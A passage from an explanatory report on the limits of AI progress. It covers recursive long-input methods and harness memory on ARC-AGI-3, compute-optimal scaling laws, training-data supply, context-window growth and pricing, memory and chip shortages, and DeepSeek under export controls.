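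4. The main model sees only a short part of what the code prints, so its own window does not fill up with the input.
5. It continues until it has an answer, which can itself be longer than the window.

They compared this method with others on GPT-5, whose window was 272,000 tokens. One task was to answer questions using 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. Another, OOLONG, gave the model a long list of questions to classify and count. In a third, the model had to list pairs of entries that met some condition. The scores in the table are percentages. For the pairs task, they reflect both the share of correct pairs that the model found and the share of its listed pairs that were correct.

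| Method | Documents (6–11 million tokens) | Classify and count (131,000 tokens) | Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Python session, no calls to other models | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Python session, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Python session, three levels of calls | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

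The documents in the first task did not fit in GPT-5's window, so the window limited what the model could do alone. Putting the input outside the model removed that limit. OpenCode, an ordinary programming agent that could read the documents from a file, did slightly better than the recursive method, so most of the gain on this task came from being able to search outside the window.

The pairs task's 32,000 tokens took up only about an eighth of GPT-5's window, but the model still scored close to zero. It scored 58% when it had a way to divide up the work, and 76% with three levels of calls. Zhang and colleagues saw models send individual lines to other copies of themselves for classification. Once each line has a label, ordinary code can check all the pairs quickly. Contradictions between contract clauses would be harder to find this way, because a short label may not show which clauses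 conflict.

The method can cost less than having a model read the whole input. On the document task, a run with one level of calls cost $0.99 on average, because the model read selectively. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having the smaller GPT-5-mini read every document would have cost between $1.50 and $2.75. Costs varied widely, and a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer became expensive. The method also depends on the model's programming skill. Qwen3-Coder made more coding errors than GPT-5, and extra levels of calls made its results worse on some tasks.

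A 2026 revision of the paper added tests on long reasoning problems with short inputs. The method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, and to 65.6% when the model also had hints on how to divide the problems. Without the hints, its score on mathematics fell from 26.0% to 5.6%, so dividing a problem badly can be worse than not dividing it.

Training can improve this skill. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of successful runs, and its scores on their main tasks rose by a median of 28%. They also trained a model with half as many parameters on 64,000-token inputs that each contained two similar passages, and it improved on million-token inputs that contained eight.

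Commercial systems use related methods. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows for details missing from the notes.

### What a system keeps between steps

The software around a model, called a harness, controls which tools the model can use and what it remembers from one request to the next. These choices can affect a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The model has to work out each game's rules and goals by playing it, so it must remember what it tried and what happened.

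The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at about $19,000.

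The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, but the difference remains when the setting is the same. At high effort, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. On the combinations of games and settings that it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens in total with the Provider Adapter. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability simply rises with the amount of input a machine processes.

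An earlier experiment comes closer to isolating the cause. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. With that harness, Sol scored 13.3%. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, Sol scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's limit was 175,000 tokens, which holds nearly the same amount of text because most of the games' text takes one token per character. The score therefore almost tripled without a significantly larger window.

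OpenAI had an interest in showing that the official harness understated its model's ability, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation. Two other companies report similar gains for Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30% with the Standard harness. NVIDIA says its agent system raised the score to 100%, and Strands Agents reports 99.95% with software whose code is public. The Strands system also gave the model tools for running commands and working with files, so better memory may account for only part of its gain.

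## Experiments that vary the amount of computing

Researchers have varied both training compute, which limits how much text a model can learn from, and inference compute, which limits how long it can work on an answer. To compare training runs, they usually measure *loss*, which is how poorly a model predicts each next token, on average, in text it has not seen. Models with a lower loss tend to do better on other tasks, but the loss does not show which abilities a model will gain.

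### How model size and data affect loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed this scaling law for how loss falls as training grows:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from its limited training. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs.

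Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. For each token, making a prediction takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much. With a fixed amount of computing, a developer can therefore train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best number of tokens per parameter. Experiments suggest that α and β are about equal. If so, the best number is (B/A)^(1/α) for any compute budget, which is about 20 when α = 0.35 and B = 2.85 × A.

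The two extra terms are then also equal, so unlimited text would remove only half of the avoidable loss. The developer could reduce the other half only by enlarging the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a model capacity-limited if it is too small for its data, and data-limited if it has too little data for its size. More input improves a capacity-limited model only slightly.

Extra compute also brings diminishing returns. With the best division of the budget, Hoffmann's avoidable loss falls as compute to the power −0.154, so halving it takes about 90 times the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. They found an exponent of −0.093, which means halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. The gains never stop on either curve,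 but the formula only describes past experiments and might not hold for much larger models.

### Dividing a training budget

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the first widely used advice on how to divide computing between model size and training text. It recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Large models of the next two years followed this pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each learned from only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

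Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division in three ways:

- They trained models of various sizes for four different lengths of time, and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They set nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes with each, and found the size with the lowest loss.
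- They fitted the formula above to the results.

These methods implied that the number of training tokens should grow as compute to the power 0.50, 0.51 or 0.54, depending on the method, compared with Kaplan's 0.27. Model size and training text should therefore grow at about the same rate, so with ten times as much compute, each should be roughly three times as large.

To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also did better on most tests than Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, Megatron-Turing NLG used almost 50% more compute than Chinchilla but was trained on only a fifth as much text. Developers could therefore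 have built better models on the same hardware by using fewer parameters and more text.

Researchers disagree about why Kaplan's advice was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues blame the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, although the best schedule depends on the length of the run. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, note that Kaplan and colleagues also did not count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model. Gundlach and colleagues cite work that adds another cause, the use of the same warm-up length for every model.

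In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann's published fit of the formula was inaccurate. Their corrected fit agreed with Hoffmann's other two methods. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), from a chipmaker, also found that about 20 tokens per parameter was close to the best ratio on a different dataset. Its formula implies that using ten times as many tokens per parameter raises the loss by only about 3% at the same compute.

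This small penalty makes it attractive to train a small model for longer than the rule recommends, because a small model takes less computing to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### Whether text or computing runs short first

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With 20 tokens per parameter, the compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². This gives

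N = √(5 × 10^26/120) ≈ 2 trillion parameters
D = 20N ≈ 41 trillion tokens.

This calculation assumes that xAI divided its compute according to Hoffmann's rule, which it may not have done. The compute figure is also uncertain, because Epoch AI based it on vague public statements from xAI. But the number of tokens is realistic, since DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the supply of text in *Will we run out of data?*, using figures up to 2024. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 130 trillion tokens. The web pages that search engines index held about 510 trillion, though that figure could be anywhere from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on without a significant loss of performance, but a model can train on the same text several times. Allowing for both, they put the effective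 supply at around 400 trillion tokens, ten times what the Grok 4 calculation requires.

Under Hoffmann's rule, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so training a model on all 400 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's total. Hardware would therefore be a tighter limit than data at Grok 4's scale.

Developers who train small models for longer use up text much sooner. If they use five times as many tokens per parameter, Villalobos and colleagues expect the supply to run out at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, 12 times Grok 4's training compute. Patel and Han write in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) that frontier models use up to 100 times Hoffmann's ratio of tokens to parameters. At 100 times that ratio, Grok 4's training compute would train a model of about 200 billion parameters on 410 trillion tokens, roughly the whole supply. A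 developer who ran out of text could still use more compute to train a larger model, but that model would cost more to run.

Some newer designs also need more text. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters, so a large model takes less computing to train. In the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov estimates that such designs need several times as many tokens per active parameter. He guesses that a leading model of 2026 used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and 1.3 trillion active parameters, which implies about 170 trillion tokens. He thinks developers still had enough text for such a model, but his figures are informal.

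There are other sources of data. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people writing full time could produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Models can produce text far more cheaply, but repeatedly training a model on its own output can make later output more uniform and less realistic. Model-generated data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the results, as in AlphaZero's training. In those fields, more computing can produce more data. Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to overcome the shortage of human text, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data limits would slow rapid AI progress without stopping it.

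### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A trained model can use more computing on a question by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though it also made the models much more expensive to run. The estimate is based on early reasoning models' results on science and mathematics tests.

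More reasoning helps most when a model still has a lot of room to improve. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, moving from low to high reasoning effort more than tripled the score with the Standard harness. It added only about two percentage points with the harness that preserved the model's reasoning, because better use of memory had already achieved most of what extra reasoning could.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 10%, that is 65% for ten attempts and 99.5% for fifty. In practice, though, a model tends to fail on the same problems repeatedly. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues had a DeepSeek model try to fix problems in real software. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250.

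The system also has to recognise which attempt is right. For software, it can do this by running tests. On problems without an automatic check, Brown and colleagues found that majority voting and scoring models stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even though further attempts kept producing correct answers. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model averaged 74% on a mathematics competition with one attempt per problem. Voting among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 with a trained scoring model raised it to 93%.

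Extra reasoning can also make a model less accurate. In 2025 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues designed simple counting questions with irrelevant details, and Claude models made more mistakes on them as they reasoned for longer. A faster chip would have shortened the reasoning time without improving the answers.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Even so, GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

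Epoch AI attributes this to post-training, the stages after pretraining that refine a model's behaviour. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training much more valuable. In Epoch AI's example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

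OpenAI might have done even better by applying these methods to a larger model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and computing power for the necessary experiments. OpenAI's total spending on computing for R&D was also growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Compute could therefore still limit OpenAI's progress even though the final training run was smaller.

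The comparison relies on outside estimates that are hard to reconcile. One Epoch AI table roughly estimates GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Another Epoch AI article puts GPT-5 at about 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total, which would make GPT-5 a larger run than GPT-4.5. It is clearer that training compute is a poor guide to ability across companies, since GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4. In Transformer's news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You also says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

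### Estimates of yearly efficiency gains

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much training compute a method needs to reach a given result. If a new method needs a third as much as the old one, the gain is threefold. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used data on past models to estimate that efficiency rose about threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

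Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares this with later estimates by Aaron Scher, by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, and by a group that again included Ho. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals, except Scher's, which is 80%.

| Study | Central estimate of yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Scher (2025) | 20× | 2× to 200× |
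| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× |

The article's best guess is a tenfold saving in compute each year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Such estimates usually come from comparing published models, and developers rarely disclose how much compute their models used. Comparing just two models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, with a fivefold saving between them. If that saving recurred every month for a year, the total would be 5^12, or about 240-million-fold.

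*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that all put progress at three- to fourfold a year, but points out that two concern the cost of training models and the other concerns the cost of running them.

Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of public model designs and datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest dataset gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest design gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years, less than the 44-fold that the two separate gains would give if multiplied.

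Most of the newer datasets were better selections from the same web archive. At a fixed compute budget, a model therefore gained more from better text than from a better design. This is hard to reconcile with the view that capability depends on the amount of input alone. But Patel and Han warn that selection may matter less for large models, which can learn from nearly everything useful, and that there is a limit to how much developers can filter a fixed supply of text.

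### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. They trained small transformers, removed improvements made since 2017, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold.

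They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory. The transformers' advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes either network more compute.

Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the trends give this total gain since 2012:

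352 (transformers) × 3.7 (Hoffmann's division of the budget) × 2.6 (other changes) ≈ 3,360.

The first two factors account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. A developer with little compute would have benefited far less from a decade of better algorithms than a developer with a lot of compute.

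The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the result extrapolates a trend across about five orders of magnitude. Modest changes in the measured exponents could change the 3,360-fold figure considerably. Few researchers have studied how best to train large LSTMs, so better training settings might narrow the gap. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had earlier looked for changes in the exponents in their data on past models and judged them negligible, but their method could not compare two designs under controlled conditions, whereas the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues did.

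If the finding holds, it gives sceptics about self-improvement a better argument than Holloway's. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a limit on computing power could also slow the improvement of algorithms. Developers could not get the full benefit of a new method without more compute, and might not discover it if it looked unremarkable in small tests.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for an extreme version of this. The usual formula for capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so doubling A doubles capability. In the extreme version, capability is min(A, T) × T, so once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't increase capability until T exceeds A.

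The paper also suggests that cause and effect may run the other way, with researchers developing methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at the scale they already had. Gundlach's experiments cannot show how many such methods remain to be found, because they tested only methods that researchers chose to develop while compute was growing.

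## Limits met by language models in commercial use

A company that sells access to a language model pays for the hardware behind every request, so it may set input limits well below what its machines could handle. Its customers also share those machines, so a company that can accept a very long document from one person may not be able to do so for a million people at once.

### Context windows from 2023 to 2026

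Advertised context windows grew fast at first. One version of Google's PaLM 2 accepted 8,000 tokens in May 2023, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 2 million a year later, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached 10 million in April 2025. Using data to June 2025, Epoch AI fitted a trend to models whose windows were among the ten longest at release and found growth of about 30-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 10 to 50.

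Much of that growth came early. The longest window grew 250-fold in the first year of the data but only fivefold in the next ten months. Claude 2 already accepted 100,000 tokens in July 2023, and from then until Llama 4 Scout the longest window grew about 14-fold a year.

Among the leading models, growth has since stalled at about a million tokens.

| Model | Date | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
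| PaLM 2-M | May 2023 | 8,000 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 100,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 2,000,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1,050,000 |

The figure for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.1*. OpenAI lists a maximum of 922,000 input tokens for Astra and reserves the rest of the context window for output. If context windows had kept growing 30-fold a year after Llama 4 Scout, they would have passed a billion tokens by September 2026.

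Hardware improved in the meantime. NVIDIA's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 141 on the older H200, according to Epoch AI. Newer model designs also need far less memory per token. A likelier reason is that longer windows were not worth their cost. In January 2025, Willison quoted Paul Gauthier, who develops the programming tool Aider, as writing that every model seemed to get confused by more than 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. Models now use long inputs much better, but they can also keep notes and search files, which reduces the need for a larger window.

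A longer window could still make some systems more capable. Epoch AI considered an AI agent that learns a job from a recording of a computer screen, at two images a second and 250 tokens per image. A million tokens would cover about half an hour of work, 10 million around six hours, and 10 billion eight months. Text takes far fewer tokens. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, everything a person reads and thinks at work in a year might fit into 35 million tokens. A model with a window of that size might learn from experience as a new employee does, if it could use the whole record well.

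### What long inputs cost

When Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, it reported promising research results with inputs of 10 million tokens, but it offered most users a limit of 128,000 tokens and a few testers 1 million. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind chose not to release the 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of its high cost. The hardware could process inputs of that length, but the cost of running them limited the product.

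In March 2024 Anthropic announced that all three Claude 3 models could take more than a million tokens, but it sold them with a window of 200,000. It said it might offer a larger window to selected customers who needed "enhanced processing power", as Willison recorded. A million-token window became more widely available only in August 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4, though Anthropic at first restricted it to customers with special terms or at least $400 of purchased credit.

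Long inputs are expensive partly because they require a lot of memory. The roughly 7 billion parameters of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M fill about 15 gigabytes, but the model needs at least 120 gigabytes to process a million tokens. The 14-billion-parameter version needs 320 gigabytes. Willison tried the smaller model on a Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory, using a prompt of about 63,000 tokens. The software's default setting cut the prompt to 2,048 tokens. When he raised the setting to 80,000, the computer ran short of memory and he stopped the program.

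A cloud provider can add chips but can still run short of memory. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, long conversations fill the accelerators' memory, so operators have to move part of the cache to slower storage.

Several providers have charged more per token for long inputs. The prices below are in dollars per million input tokens.

| Model | Date of price | Threshold (tokens) | Price below | Price above |
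|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 128,000 | 3.50 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 200,000 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 200,000 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | none | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 272,000 | 10.00 | 20.00 |

In August 2025, Anthropic began charging a higher rate for Claude Sonnet 4 requests with more than 200,000 input tokens. The higher rate applied to every token, including the first 200,000, so an input of 200,000 tokens cost $0.60 and one of 201,000 cost $1.21. The output price for these requests also rose, from $15 to $22.50 per million tokens.

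Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced the end of the surcharge on long prompts for those two models in March 2026. A request of 900,000 tokens now costs the same per token as one of 9,000. A later Anthropic price list also gives a single price at every length for Claude Mythos 5.1, which has limited availability. Willison noted in March that Google still charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000. OpenAI kept the surcharge for Astra, doubling the input price of the whole request and raising the output price by half.

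Standard attention would roughly justify a doubled price. In a model built like Llama 3.1 405B, an input of about 196,000 tokens takes twice as much arithmetic per token as a very short one. But the companies don't publish their designs, so the match may be a coincidence. Prices are also an imperfect guide to costs. Anthropic may have found cheaper ways to process long inputs, or it may spread the cost over all its customers. It did not raise the basic price to pay for the change, since Sonnet 4.6 costs the same as Sonnet 4 did below the threshold.

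Caching has cut the price of long inputs more than the end of the surcharge did. In 2024 Google began storing the processed form of a prompt, which halved the price of each later prompt that began with the same text. It charged $4.50 per million tokens for every hour of storage, in effect renting out memory. Anthropic now charges $0.25 per million tokens to reread cached input on Claude Fable 5.1, a fortieth of the normal price. If a programming assistant makes 100 requests in quick succession, each with the same 200,000 tokens of code, reading the code afresh every time would cost $200, while storing it once and rereading it 99 times would cost about $7.50.

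### Whether the world has enough chips

Even if customers can afford long requests, providers may not have enough chips to serve them all. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's newest chips, NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300, could have produced at the end of 2025 if all 3.4 million of them had run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. These chips provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

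Reading input mainly uses arithmetic and writing output mainly uses memory bandwidth, so a chip can do both at once for different users. Whichever resource has more total work limits the chip's speed. Serving many users together saves bandwidth because the chips load the model's weights once for the whole group. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, a larger group increases total output until about 870 users share a rack of 72 chips, after which arithmetic is the limit. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches that point at 130 users.

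Epoch AI then adjusted the calculation to match 111 test runs on real machines. The best fit had the chips achieving 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their peak bandwidth. For requests that each produce 1,000 tokens of output, it gave these totals:

| Input per request (tokens) | Worldwide output (tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

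Making the input 16 times as long reduces the output 40-fold. A provider that lists a million-token window may therefore not be able to let every customer fill it.

Epoch AI compared growth in computing capacity with several measures of demand. Google's token traffic and an estimate of worldwide traffic had both grown about tenfold in a year, while the capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. If both rates continued, demand per unit of capacity would almost triple every year.

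At the time of the estimate, though, the chips had spare capacity for short and medium inputs. Worldwide traffic was about 5 billion tokens a second, most of it probably input, and the chips could have handled all of it running Kimi K2.6. A shortage appeared only if every software engineer who used AI daily was assumed to use it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. Those engineers would have needed between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, and with the longest inputs the chips could produce only 500 million.

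The tenfold growth was also in tokens that providers actually served, so they must have found the capacity, perhaps by running smaller models, improving their software, or using idle chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that its demand figures mix large and small models and that its comparison leaves out rapid gains in efficiency. It expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models and everyday users to move to smaller ones that will soon match today's best.

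In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. These figures describe the computing power added each quarter, whereas Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 describes total computing power. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate. Growth in additions appears to have slowed further since 2024, but this slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

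According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents, which tend to work with long inputs, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold growth is still less than tenfold, but it narrows the gap considerably.

A leading developer's computing power can also grow faster than the world's supply if the developer takes a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. Much of that stock was still used for other work, such as running recommender systems.

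### The memory shortage

Memory makes up a growing part of the cost of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the share for arithmetic circuits stayed at 13% to 14%. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. The shares are uncertain because component prices vary between contracts. In the worst case, memory's share at the end of 2025 could be anywhere from 54% to 73%.

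Memory's larger share of costs does not prove a shortage, because newer chips also carry more memory. But Epoch AI separately found that chip production in 2025 was limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the process that joins memory to the processor), not by the supply of arithmetic circuits.

SK Hynix, a South Korean company, makes more than half of the world's high-bandwidth memory. In August 2026 its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said the memory shortage could continue through the end of 2030, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). In July he had called 2027 potentially the worst year for supply in the industry's history, TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* reports. The company repeated the 2030 forecast in October, and by then long-term agreements covered more than half of its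 production capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

SK Hynix has an interest in making memory sound scarce, since customers who fear a shortage accept higher prices and longer contracts. Its quarterly revenue had just reached a record $78.3 billion (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). But Jensen Huang, chief executive of its customer NVIDIA, also expects the shortage to last several years, and the bank UBS expects supplies of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, to fall short until at least mid-2028. Computing power may not be scarce everywhere, since TechCentral reports that Meta was looking for ways to sell spare AI capacity.

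The memory chip shortage comes from a lack of factories and materials, not a physical limit on memory. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said in March 2026 that the supply of silicon wafers was more than 20% below demand and that securing more would take four to five years. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* adds that nearly all new investment was going into high-bandwidth memory, where profits are highest. SK Hynix's new plant in Indiana will not begin volume production until 2029.

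For now, AI companies can outbid other buyers for memory. As memory makers moved production to AI chips, ordinary memory became scarce and expensive, and the research firm Gartner predicted that PC shipments would fall by 10.4% in 2026 and smartphone shipments by 8.4%. In June 2026, US trade associations for carmakers, medical device manufacturers and other industries asked the Trump administration to act on the shortage, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. The AI industry may therefore keep growing for some time even if the total memory supply grows slowly, though it would pay more per chip.

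### Usage limits and a closed product

Some providers have rationed their services. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that in 2026 Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their allowances faster during peak hours. Anthropic also stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Epoch AI adds that Anthropic encouraged customers to use its models at quieter times, which makes sense only if its chips were busiest during peak hours.

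With more chips, Anthropic could have let subscribers who reached their usage limits do more work. But a subscriber who has to wait until evening still gets the same model, so a quota reduces the amount of work the model does without lowering the quality of each answer.

Rationing can also affect quality. A few weeks before the new quotas, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. If the model then reasoned for less time, it may have done worse on hard problems. A shortage of chips may explain the change, but the company could also have wanted faster answers.

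OpenAI's decision to close Sora, its video generator, is similarly ambiguous evidence of a chip shortage. The company began shutting Sora down as its programming tool Codex reached four million developers a week. Video generation takes a lot of computing, so closing Sora would free chips for Codex. But a company with plenty of chips might also close a product that made less money. Either way, the decision affected which services OpenAI ran and did not stop it from developing better language models.

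### Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. This resembles an experiment in which one group of developers gets worse hardware than another. DeepSeek is the best-known developer in the group with worse hardware.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The H800 matched the H100's speed at AI arithmetic, but its links to neighbouring chips carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it must send each token to the chips that hold the parameters it needs, and slow links could have left those chips waiting for data.

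According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, its engineers dealt with limited communication between chips by designing the model to send each token to at most four servers and by arranging the work so that chips could calculate and communicate at the same time. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip (15%) to manage the traffic, although a developer with H100s would have needed to set some aside too.

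A shortage of chips seems to have limited DeepSeek more than slow links did. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because its training had used fewer FLOP. The company planned to close the gap with more pretraining compute.

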